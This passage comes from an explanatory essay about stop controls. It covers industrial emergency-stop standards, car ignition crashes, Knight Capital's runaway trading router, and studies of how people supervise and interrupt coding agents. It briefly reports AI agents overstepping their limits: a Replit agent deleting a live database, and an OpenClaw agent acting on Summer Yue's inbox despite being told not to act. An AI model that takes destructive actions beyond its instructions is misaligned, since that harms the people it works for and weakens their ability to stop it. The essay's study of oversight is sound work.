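People's sense of control may still not match the control they have. The riders at Davis station could have stopped the escalator, but for twenty minutes nobody acted as if they could. Conversely, at a pedestrian crossing where a timer runs the lights, someone can press a sham button, see the light change and believe that the button worked.

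Klein and colleagues' button would have ended the noise, but nobody pressed it, so a button connected to nothing would have produced the same results. Participants had only the experimenter's word that it worked. Any comfort they took from it is therefore no evidence that a stop control needs to function, and a company that cared only about how its customers felt could install one that did nothing.

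The evidence on how easily people fall for sham controls is less clear. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described an "illusion of control", in which people expect to succeed more often than the odds justify. According to *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, four later experiments by Kuhberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber cast doubt on how robust the illusion is. Practice probably matters too, because someone who can press a button many times and watch the light may learn what the button does. People seldom press a stop control, so a broken one can go unnoticed until they need it.

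Much of the harm from noise is how it makes people feel, so feeling better about it reduces the harm, but a wrong account number on an invoice does the same damage however the clerk feels. Reassurance could even make things worse if a clerk who trusts the Stop button pays less attention to the invoices. The noise experiments also left out most of what makes software difficult to stop. Participants could not fail to notice the noise, the button was within reach, and pressing it would have left no work half-finished. The experiments can suggest how a stop control affects people's stress and their willingness to carry on, but not how often one would prevent harm.

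A sham control may also do harm once people find out it doesn't work. In learned helplessness, people who have found that nothing they do makes a difference become worse at helping themselves later, when they could. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) studied this in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man* by exposing some college students to an unpleasant tone they could switch off and others to one they couldn't, then testing how well both groups escaped when escape was possible. A clerk who has pressed a Stop button that does nothing a few times may not bother with one that works.

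## How emergency stops work on machines and vehicles

A stop button on factory machinery has to work, not just reassure people, because the person pressing it may have a sleeve caught in the rollers. ISO first published ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, as *Safety of machinery* (1996). The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), covers most machinery, but not hand-held machines or those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

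### What ISO 13850 requires

An emergency stop has to be available and working at all times, according to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2015 edition. A technician clearing a jam needs it as much as an operator does during a normal run. The 1996 edition told designers to consider regular testing of stops that people seldom use. It also warned about portable control panels, because the red button on an unplugged panel looks the same as one that works.

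An emergency stop must override every other function in every operating mode. If a machine finished its programmed cycle before stopping, it could crush a hand. The only exception is equipment for freeing trapped people, which the stop must not disable. If a press has closed on someone's fingers, disabling the mechanism that opens it would keep them trapped.

People must also be able to recognise and reach the control. The button is red, on a yellow background where practicable. Every operator's station needs one, and so does any other place where people may have to stop the machine. Designers must consider everyone who might need the control, including untrained people such as escalator riders. Beside a long conveyor, the control can be a cord running the full length, which lets a worker stop the belt from anywhere along it.

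Pressing an emergency stop button must force its electrical contacts apart through rigid parts, not a spring, because a spring could break while the button still feels normal. A European Commission document on emergency stop devices recommends the same for electrical switches. If the pull cord on a machine such as a conveyor snaps, the machine must stop by itself, because the workers beside it would otherwise have no way to stop it.

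When someone presses the button, it latches, which means it stays in and keeps the stop command active until a person releases it by hand. Without the latch, the machine could start again as soon as the person let go, perhaps while a colleague was reaching in to help. The button must also not be able to latch without sending the command, so anyone who sees it pushed in can tell that the command was sent.

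Releasing the button must not restart the machine. It only allows someone to start the machine again with a separate action. If several people have pressed different buttons, all of them have to be released first, so a worker at one end of a conveyor can't restart it while another has a hand in the far end. A pull cord's reset should be somewhere with a view of the whole cord. Where that isn't practicable, someone has to inspect the full length of the machinery to find out why the cord was pulled.

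The 2015 edition also covers how much each button stops, which may be one section, a whole machine or a group of machines. Boxes will pile up if a button stops one conveyor but not the one feeding it. Workers may hesitate to press a button that stops the whole factory. The manager who could stop one misbehaving agent only by stopping all forty-one had a similar problem.

### Why guards come first

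ISO's emergency stop standard does not allow designers to use an emergency stop as a substitute for guards, only as a backup for when they fail. A diagram in the 1996 edition shows the process beginning when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary. With a saw, that may be after the blade has touched someone. A guard over the blade protects people who are distracted, or who can't press the button because both hands are caught.

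Some safeguards stop the machine automatically. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page from ABB's robot controller manual on ManualsLib, describes safety inputs connected to devices that detect people. These can stop the robot when someone walks in, even if that person hasn't noticed it moving.

An emergency stop must not make a machine's guards less effective. If cutting the power also unlocked the door in front of a saw, someone could reach the blade while it was still turning.

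The same reasoning applies to the clerk's invoices. A program with a stop button still needs to compare the account number with the company's records because, unlike the button, that check could prevent the first wrong invoice.

### Three ways to stop a robot arm

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains them for robot arms. Suppose an arm is swinging a steel plate from one bench to another when a worker steps too close.

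A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so nothing controls how the arm slows down. Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains that a motor without power coasts to a halt unless something mechanical stops it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts, since it can still injure them after someone has pressed the button.

In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the arm to a controlled halt and then lose power. ABB's controller uses the motors for braking and cuts their power after about one second. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the motors keep their power and can hold the arm in position. This is closest to a pause, because the arm is ready to continue.

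An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 leaves the motors powered, so a fault in the control system could move a machine's arm again while a worker is underneath it. wenglor's *Stop Category* also rules out category 2 in case of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

The choice between category 0 and category 1 depends on a risk assessment of the particular machine. Category 0 doesn't depend on the motors braking correctly, which helps if the fault is in the system that controls them. Category 1 does, but it may stop a fast, heavy arm sooner than letting it coast.

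### When cutting the power is dangerous

If the arm holds its steel plate with an electromagnet, an emergency stop that cut power to everything would release the plate, which could fall on the worker the stop is meant to protect.

ISO requires that an emergency stop create no additional hazards. It notes that some equipment may have to keep running, such as brakes and magnetic chucks, which hold a metal part in place while a machine works on it. The requirement to remove power in an emergency applies to the actuators, the parts that make the machine move, so a robot arm's motors can lose power while its magnet stays on.

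Power can also be removed from the moving parts without switching off the motor. ISO's examples include using a clutch to disconnect the parts from a running motor and blocking the supply of fluid to a hydraulic ram. A designer therefore has to distinguish parts that do harm by moving from those that prevent harm by holding a load. Software can have something like a held load, such as a payment that has left one account but not yet reached another.

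Cars have a similar problem because the engine also helps with steering and braking. A driver who switches it off on the motorway loses that help just when they need to steer to the side of the road and stop.

### Pressing a stop by mistake

An emergency stop button that is easy to reach is also easy to press by mistake. ISO permits measures against accidental pressing as long as they don't make the button harder to reach.

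In *Design as Practiced* (1996), Norman, a usability expert then working at Apple, describes the company's trouble with the power switch on several Macintosh models. The switch was a button directly below the floppy disk slot. Macintoshes ejected disks through software, but some customers didn't know this and pressed the button to eject a disk. This turned off the computer, and they could lose their work.

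These customers pressed the button on purpose because they thought it ejected a disk, and its position encouraged the mistake. A cover would protect a switch from accidental bumps, but preventing this error required moving the button or making it look different. The red and yellow of an emergency stop help prevent such confusion, since few people would take a large red button for a disk eject.

Apple had found that customers who could see a power switch used it instead of the Shut Down command, which closes files safely. That was a reason to hide the switch, but people needed to be able to find it when the system crashed, because the Shut Down command stopped working too. Norman expected the problem to be easy to fix, but after three months, about ten draft proposals and meetings with roughly 30 people, the committee was still working on it.

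The final proposal was a power key on the keyboard that normally started an orderly shutdown but forced the computer off if held for more than five seconds. A switch on the back would also try an orderly shutdown on the first press and cut the power on the second. Norman wasn't happy with the result and conceded that users might never discover the five-second hold.

The switch on the back resembles the INTERRUPT key that Smith and Mosier gave as an example of bad design, because a second press does something different from the first. The switch is easier to defend, though, because both presses are meant to shut the computer down, the second more forcefully. A user who presses twice in a panic may lose some work, but the computer still turns off.

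### The 2009 Lexus crash

The start button in some Toyota and Lexus cars was a similar compromise between preventing accidental shutoffs and letting the driver stop the engine in an emergency. A tap switched off the engine when the car was parked, but the driver had to hold the button for three seconds while the car was moving.

On August 28, 2009, Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer, was driving three family members near San Diego in a Lexus ES 350 that a dealership had lent him that morning. The accelerator stuck, and a passenger called 911. The car was travelling at more than 100 miles per hour (160 km/h) when it hit another vehicle at the end of the highway and then an embankment. All four people in the Lexus died.

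Hill (2009), a sergeant in the San Diego sheriff's department, sent federal investigators the department's report on the crash. According to the report, the crash happened because a rubber floor mat, made for a Lexus SUV and not clipped down, trapped the accelerator pedal. The car was too badly damaged for investigators to examine other possible causes. The brakes showed signs of long, hard use and had probably failed from overheating.

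Nobody knows whether Saylor pressed the start button. The sheriff's department thought it unlikely that he knew about the three-second hold, and the dashboard had no instructions for it. The manual for his own Lexus described it, but he had left that car at the dealership with the manual in the glove box.

The driver may have had time to use the button. One witness saw the car on the shoulder at about 25 miles per hour with its hazard lights flashing, then saw it pass at 80 to 90 within about a minute. Still, three seconds is a long time to hold a button that a driver expects to work immediately. At 100 miles per hour, a car travels about 440 feet (134 metres) in that time.

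A man who had borrowed the same car a few days earlier gave better evidence about the button. He accelerated to get in front of a truck and took his foot off the accelerator, but the car sped up to 80 or 85 miles per hour. While braking, he pressed the start button "a few times", but the engine kept running. He slowed the car to between 25 and 30 miles per hour, pulled onto the shoulder and shifted into neutral. The engine raced loudly, but the car stopped. He then found the accelerator stuck under the mat.

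The borrower noticed the trouble, reached the button and pressed it. The button was working as designed, but he didn't know he had to hold it down. He told the dealership's receptionist that the mat had probably caused the problem. She first told investigators that she had never received a complaint about a loan car, but later remembered an older couple reporting that the mat had sent the car to full throttle.

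NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), a proposal from the US road-safety regulator, describes another such case, a 2007 crash involving a Toyota Camry. The Camry's driver pressed the power button several times, not knowing that it had to be held for three seconds. The Camry hit another car and killed the other driver.

NASA engineers who helped NHTSA investigate unintended acceleration in Toyotas explained why the design was likely to fail. Manufacturers required a long press to switch off a moving car so that nobody would do it by bumping the button. But in an emergency people do what they have practised, and drivers had practised a quick press every time they parked. They were therefore likely to press too briefly, and repeating a short press doesn't help.

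### What the regulator proposed

In December 2011, NHTSA proposed that drivers hold the button for half a second to stop the engine, whether the car was parked or moving. The engine would have to stop within one second of the first push and stay off until the driver restarted it. NHTSA expected the half-second hold to prevent most accidental stops, and suggested that manufacturers could prevent more by putting the button where an arm or a bracelet wouldn't catch it.

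The proposal's best feature was probably that drivers would use the same motion to park and to make an emergency stop. Every time they parked, they would get the kind of practice with the stop that Shneiderman wanted for operators.

The Society of Automotive Engineers had recommended that two or three presses in a row also stop a moving car's engine. NHTSA left this out because it thought drivers would have no reason to press repeatedly if the first press worked. It would still have helped drivers who jabbed at the button too quickly, and it might have worked for the man who borrowed the Lexus.

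NHTSA also considered requiring a separate red switch in plain view, which drivers would ideally use for every stop. Motorcycles already needed a separate engine stop control on the right handlebar. But a new switch would make cars more expensive, and NHTSA had no evidence that drivers would find it easier to use in an emergency than an improved start button.

Some manufacturers instead had the button shift a moving car into neutral. The engine could no longer drive the wheels but still assisted with steering and braking. This is like ISO's example of disconnecting a running motor with a clutch. NHTSA objected that drivers expected the engine to go quiet and might do something dangerous if it didn't. It also noted that drivers had coped for years with losing power assistance when they turned off a car with a key.

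Neutral seems the better choice for a driver who still has to steer through traffic, provided the car makes clear what has happened. The noise of the racing engine is a drawback, but the borrower described earlier heard it and still stopped safely in neutral. NHTSA was open to changing its mind and asked for comments on which risk was greater.

NHTSA had limited evidence for the proposal. It relied largely on drivers' complaints, most of them uninvestigated, and acknowledged that it could not estimate the national benefit. Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Has the Most Keyless Ignition Related Deaths, But Takes no Action* (2019) recounts that both carmakers and safety advocates criticised the wider package, which included alarms for people who left a car running. Carmakers thought the alarms would annoy customers, and the advocates wanted engines to shut off automatically.

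NHTSA never adopted the half-second rule. The eCFR's *Standard No. 114; Theft protection and rollaway prevention*, as current in August 2026, does not specify how long a driver must hold the button.

In a car with brake-throttle override, pressing the brake overrides the accelerator, even if the pedal is stuck. NHTSA proposed requiring this feature in 2012 but withdrew the proposal in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019), because every new light vehicle on the US market had it by the 2018 model year.

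For a trapped accelerator pedal, a brake override is a better solution than an engine stop button with a shorter hold time. Drivers in a runaway car already press the brake, so they don't need to know that the override exists. It also leaves the engine running to assist with steering and braking. The override may not help with every fault, and some commenters on the 2012 proposal worried about electronic failures that it would not fix. A separate way to switch off the engine is still useful as a backup.

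### The passenger in a circling Waymo

A passenger in a driverless taxi may not be able to reach the brake. In December 2024, Mike Johns was taking a Waymo car to the airport in Phoenix when the car began driving in circles around a parking lot. A support agent spoke to him through the car's speakers. Johns told the agent that he had his seat belt on and couldn't get out, according to Fortune's *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (2025).

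Johns did have a stop control. Ars Technica's *I'm getting dizzy* quotes a Waymo support page that tells passengers to tap "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen to end a ride early. The car then looks for a safe place to stop. The video doesn't make clear whether he tried this.

According to Torque News' *Help My Waymo Robotaxi Keeps Circling Airport Parking Lot*, the agent told Johns that she couldn't make the car pull over and asked him to use the app. Each may have been waiting for the other to stop the car.

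Accounts differ on how the circling ended. In ABC13's *A man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025), Johns says he worked out a fix. The Autopian's *Man Claims To Have Been Trapped In A Circling Waymo* points out that Johns's video ends with a remote operator stopping the car, and argues that he was never really trapped. Waymo said the ride was delayed by about five minutes, it had not charged Johns, and a software update had fixed the problem. Johns caught his flight but said nobody had explained to him why the car circled.

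The Autopian is right that the button matters, because being able to end the ride puts a passenger in a much better position. But Johns was dizzy, worried about missing his flight and already talking to the company, so it wouldn't be surprising if he didn't think to look for a button. The agent's instructions would have been more useful if she had been able to stop the car herself.

"Pull over" is also not an emergency stop in the ISO sense. The car's software has to find a place to stop and drive there, which takes time, and that software may be the cause of the trouble. In this case, a fault in the route to the airport might not have affected pulling over, but a more general fault could have.

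An immediate stop would avoid that dependence and would probably have been harmless in a parking lot, but it could cause a crash in the middle lane of a motorway. To handle both cases, the car could pull over on the first request and stop where it is if the passenger insists, like the Macintosh switch that tried an orderly shutdown first.

A stopped vehicle is not always safe for its passenger. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and asked the woman inside for her number. The car correctly stopped for the people in its way, but she needed it to drive away, so a stop button would not have helped her.

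If a car keeps going in circles with no passenger aboard, the company has to deal with it. Jalopnik's *Empty Waymo Robotaxi Loops Roundabout 37 Times* reports one such case and notes that Waymo's staff cannot drive the car remotely.

Passengers' options also depend on how the car is built. Johns wondered whether to climb into the driver's seat, though he wasn't sure he could control the car from there. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (2026) proposed changes to a rule on gear shifts to accommodate automated vehicles without manual driving controls. Passengers in such a car would have no brake pedal to press and could not shift into neutral the way the borrower of the Lexus did. Unless the manufacturer provides a separate emergency stop, they would have to rely on the car's software or the company's staff to stop it.

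## Noticing trouble and reaching the control in time

The passenger circling the Phoenix parking lot could take a few minutes to look for the right button because each lap did little harm. A program deleting email could empty a mailbox in the same few minutes. The loss before a stop takes effect depends on how fast both the system and the person act.

### The time budget

A rough formula for the loss is

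damage = rate of action × (time to notice + time to reach + time to deliver + time to halt).

The four times are those of the first four steps of a stop, counted from the first wrong action.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to tidy a mailbox, and it starts deleting messages the owner wanted to keep. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Control on the same computer | Control on another computer | Same computer, agent capped |
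|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 40 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| Reach | 10 s | 115 s | 10 s |
| Deliver | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Halt | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 60 s | 165 s | 60 s |
| Rate of deletion | 3 per second | 3 per second | 1 every 5 seconds |
| Messages lost | 180 | 495 | 12 |

Slowing a system down is part of making it stoppable. The owner loses 315 messages by walking to the other computer, and a user of an agent called OpenClaw had to make a similar dash in 2026. The cap saves 168 messages. To lose as few without it, the owner would have to complete all four steps in four seconds, which hardly anyone could do. Even if the owner had to walk, a capped agent would delete only 33 messages.

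Capped at one deletion every five seconds, an agent takes more than four hours to delete 3,000 messages, compared with about 17 minutes at full speed. The delay may not matter overnight, but it would annoy someone waiting for the result. A designer could apply the cap only to actions that are hard to undo and let the agent read and sort at full speed.

The formula also gives every action the same weight, though some do far more harm than others. The Replit agent that deleted a founder's live database did most of its damage at once, so a lower rate would have prevented little of it. The time to notice may also depend on the rate. If the owner becomes suspicious only after ten wrong messages have vanished, that takes about three seconds at full speed and 50 seconds under the cap, but ten messages are gone in both cases.

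A limit on the number of actions restricts the damage an agent can do even if nobody notices a problem. An agent that has to wait for a check after every 50 deletions can't delete more than 50 messages between checks. Many organisations already keep runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

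### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The program was an order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

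In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server on August 1, it ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the original orders.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Averaged over the 45 minutes, the router made about 1,500 trades a second and each minute of delay cost about $10 million, though the loss may not have built up evenly.

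Starting at 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The emails probably looked less like a warning at the time than they do in hindsight, but a technician who had followed up the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to investigate before the market opened at 9:30.

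When the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position growing in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring program didn't display limits or raise alarms, so staff had to know the limit themselves. The program also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where these trades were coming from.

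Knight's staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Staff therefore saw a symptom early but kept looking for the cause while the losses grew. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have shortened the delay. Disconnecting would also have held up ordinary customers' orders, which is normally a good reason for a broker to hesitate, but it was a poor reason when losses were running at $10 million a minute.

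An automatic stop would have acted faster than staff following any rule. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a stop tied to the account's $2 million limit could have acted within seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had not connected the limit on this account to the router. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. In a press release, the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

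### Why watching automation is hard

Thirty years earlier, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, had explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people are badly suited to this kind of supervision. The paper dealt mainly with chemical plants and power stations, where computers ran the process and an operator watched for faults.

Bainbridge noted, citing experiments on vigilance, that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators of reliable systems have to watch displays like this. The usual remedy is an automatic audible alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

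Speed is another obstacle. Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge argued that if a person must check the details, the computer has to use methods the person can follow and work at a pace the person can match, even if this is technically less efficient. This is another reason for the cap on the mailbox agent, since its owner could read one subject line every five seconds but not three every second.

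Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

In Bainbridge's account, the faster things go wrong, the less of the stopping should be left to people. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An operator can shut a process down by hand if it can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that takes only seconds needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concluded that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

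The half-hour limit may not apply directly to AI agents, which often produce a steady stream of messages. People may watch the screen and still miss an error because the work looks right. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people, who each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. One of the researchers was Pattie Maes, who had defended delegation to software agents in 1997.

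The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden error in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They readily spotted the visible failures but fixed the hidden errors in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

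Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. People who often used agents did no better than people who seldom did, although better programmers caught more. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These two groups are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty.

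The participants in this experiment reviewed finished code with no time limit. Someone trying to spot the same error while the agent is still working has less information. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent ran in the background.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists ways to detect fading attention. An employer can plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them, or check whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Moving people between tasks may keep them more alert. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors carry some of that risk, though probably less if the software reveals each one immediately afterwards.

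### How often people interrupt coding agents

The best data on people stopping agents come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. They could also interrupt it at any point.

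Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is one run of the agent, from when it starts working until it stops.

In Anthropic's reading, experienced users have changed how they supervise. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* focuses more on how low both rates are. It says the interruption rate rises slightly and that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted.

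Both readings fit the figures, because a rate can nearly double and still be low. Neither rate shows how often people should have interrupted. If the agent went wrong in 9 percent of turns and users caught every case, they supervised the agent very well, but if it went wrong in 30 percent, they missed most of the problems.

People often used the stop control to steer the agent, and their reasons for interrupting suggest that most of these stops were not emergencies. Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical information or corrections. In another 17 percent, the user interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

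The typical turn also lasted only about 45 seconds. An owner who needed 60 seconds to stop the mailbox agent could not interrupt a turn that short before it ended. The longest turns give the owner more time to step in, but they also give the agent more time to do damage. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for the rise. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. People who found the agent hard to control may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, which would leave a more skilled group at that level.

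*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset from outside the company, contains almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents, most of it with Claude Code. These users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns and objected afterwards in 45.7 percent, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its code had failed. Although they were early adopters, they interrupted about as rarely as the beginners in Anthropic's study. The two studies may not count interruptions in exactly the same way.

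People in this sample complained about finished work roughly ten times as often as they stopped work in progress. By the time they complained, the agent may have done a lot. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each user message led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 5 for users whom the company's model rated as novices at the task and 12 for those it rated as experts.

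Programmers can usually object late without much harm, because they can throw the code away. In Baumann and colleagues' data, only 59 percent of the code the agents produced ended up in the users' saved versions. The clerk can't take back an invoice that a customer has already received, so programmers' habits could do more harm in an accounts office.

### Approving each action or watching and interrupting

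When an agent needs a person's approval before it acts, the person doesn't have to react quickly. The agent waits, even if the person is at lunch, and a mistake the person catches does no damage. With only a Stop button, the agent keeps acting until somebody comes back and presses it.

The weakness of approval is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that users approve 97 percent of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who approved the agent's commands while working on coding tasks. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with an obviously dangerous command.

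Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They were not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic was also defending its recent decision to replace most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, Bainbridge's account of monitoring would predict the decline within sessions.

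Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those the agent proposed for a whole task. People may look harder at one large decision than at the fortieth small one. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is seldom a reason to refuse a routine command.

Watching an agent and interrupting it requires fewer decisions than approving every action, but the agent can do harm until the stop takes effect, and the person has to be present. In its February study, Anthropic advised regulators not to require approval of every action, arguing that such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The testers' results support that advice, but the experiment did not test whether people watching a run would have stopped it in time, so it doesn't show that interruption is safe.

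Approval makes most sense for the few actions that a person could never undo, such as deleting a database, because people can give a rare request proper attention. Interruption suits long series of small actions with reversible effects. The clerk might approve the bank details and the first invoice, then let the agent send the remaining invoices slowly with a Stop button in view.

Programmers already combine several ways of overseeing agents. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before a run, planning the work with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing it afterwards. Setting limits and planning reduce how much depends on someone watching the run.

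### Reaching the control without a mouse

Some people take longer than others to reach a control. Someone who cannot use a mouse may move through a page by pressing Tab, which jumps from one link or button to the next. If the Stop button comes after 40 other items and each press takes half a second, reaching it takes 20 seconds. A system deleting three messages a second would delete 60 in that time. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a prominent button that helps someone using a mouse may not help someone using a keyboard.

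The W3C, the web's main standards body, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which include two relevant rules, both at Level A, the most basic level. The simpler one, explained in W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.2 No Keyboard Trap (Level A)*, is that a user who can move into part of a page with the keyboard must also be able to leave it with the keyboard. If leaving takes anything other than the arrow keys, Tab or another standard method, the page must tell the user how.

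Without this rule, a blind user could be stuck in a text box while an agent runs, unable to reach the Stop button elsewhere on the page. W3C mentions Esc as a common way out, and a designer could use the same key to stop the agent. People would then use a motion they already practise, as NHTSA wanted for the start button in cars. But someone pressing Esc to close a pop-up might halt the run by accident, so it would be better for the key to pause the run than to cancel it.

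The other rule, explained in W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.2 Pause, Stop, Hide (Level A)*, is closer to a stop control. If moving, blinking or scrolling content starts automatically, lasts more than five seconds and appears alongside other content, users must have a way to pause, stop or hide it, unless the movement is essential. Movement can make a page unusable for people with attention deficits, and people who read slowly may not finish the text before it changes. Content that updates itself, such as a list of share prices, has no five-second allowance, but a page can instead let users control how often the content updates.

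A pause must also leave the user free to do other things. An animation that stops only while the user keeps it selected does not meet this requirement. W3C recommends a single control for everything that moves on a page, so that users don't have to find and stop each item separately. A person running several agents would also benefit from a single control, as long as they could still stop one agent alone.

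Content that flashes more than three times a second can trigger a seizure if it is large and bright enough. W3C treats flashing more strictly and does not accept an off button as a remedy, because the seizure could begin before most users managed to press it. Bainbridge similarly concluded that when a plant can fail within seconds, designers have to prevent the harm because a person cannot react in time.

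WCAG does not require a way to stop an agent's work. Its rule on moving content may not apply even to an agent's scrolling activity log, since the user started the agent on purpose. If a page has a pause button for the log, the label should make clear that the button pauses only the display. Otherwise, a user who pauses the log may think the agent has stopped while it goes on deleting messages.

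## How a stop command reaches an AI agent

Typing "stop" to an AI agent can make a person think it has stopped working, much as pausing its log can. The word appears in the chat and the agent seems to be replying, but the work continues.

Suppose the clerk's invoice agent runs on a server and takes instructions through a messaging app. A customer rings about the old account number while the clerk is on a bus, and the clerk types "stop" on a phone. Whether the next invoice goes out then depends on software the clerk can't see.

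### Through the model or outside it

The message goes first to the agent software, which checks whether it is a command for the software itself. If it is, the software can cancel its current request to the model, end the action in progress and block any new actions. This stop happens outside the model, so it works regardless of what the model would have done next. The operating system can also stop the agent this way, by shutting down the agent software.

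If the software doesn't recognise a command, it treats the message as conversation. It holds the message in a queue and later adds it to the text it sends to the model. The model may then reply that it is stopping and request no more actions. Stopping through the model can fail in more ways than a command the software recognises. The message may stay in the queue until the run is over, or the model may misread it or carry on regardless. Any action the software has already started also continues while the message waits and the model responds. If that action is a single command to email invoices to every customer left on the list, all the invoices may arrive before the model agrees to stop.

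The advantage of sending a stop through the model is that people can use ordinary language. The clerk could write "finish the one you're on, then leave out anyone who has already paid", which no fixed command would cover. This makes the model a good recipient for corrections but a poor one for emergency stops, since its misunderstanding of the job may have caused the emergency.

In a chat, corrections and emergency stops go into the same text box. The clerk can't tell by looking which route a message will take.

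### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on its owner's computer as a personal assistant. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked it to check her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced on February 23.

This had worked well on what Yue called her toy inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history of a run grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. Yue believes her instruction disappeared during compaction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report, adds that the agent may have gone back to behaving as it had in the toy inbox.

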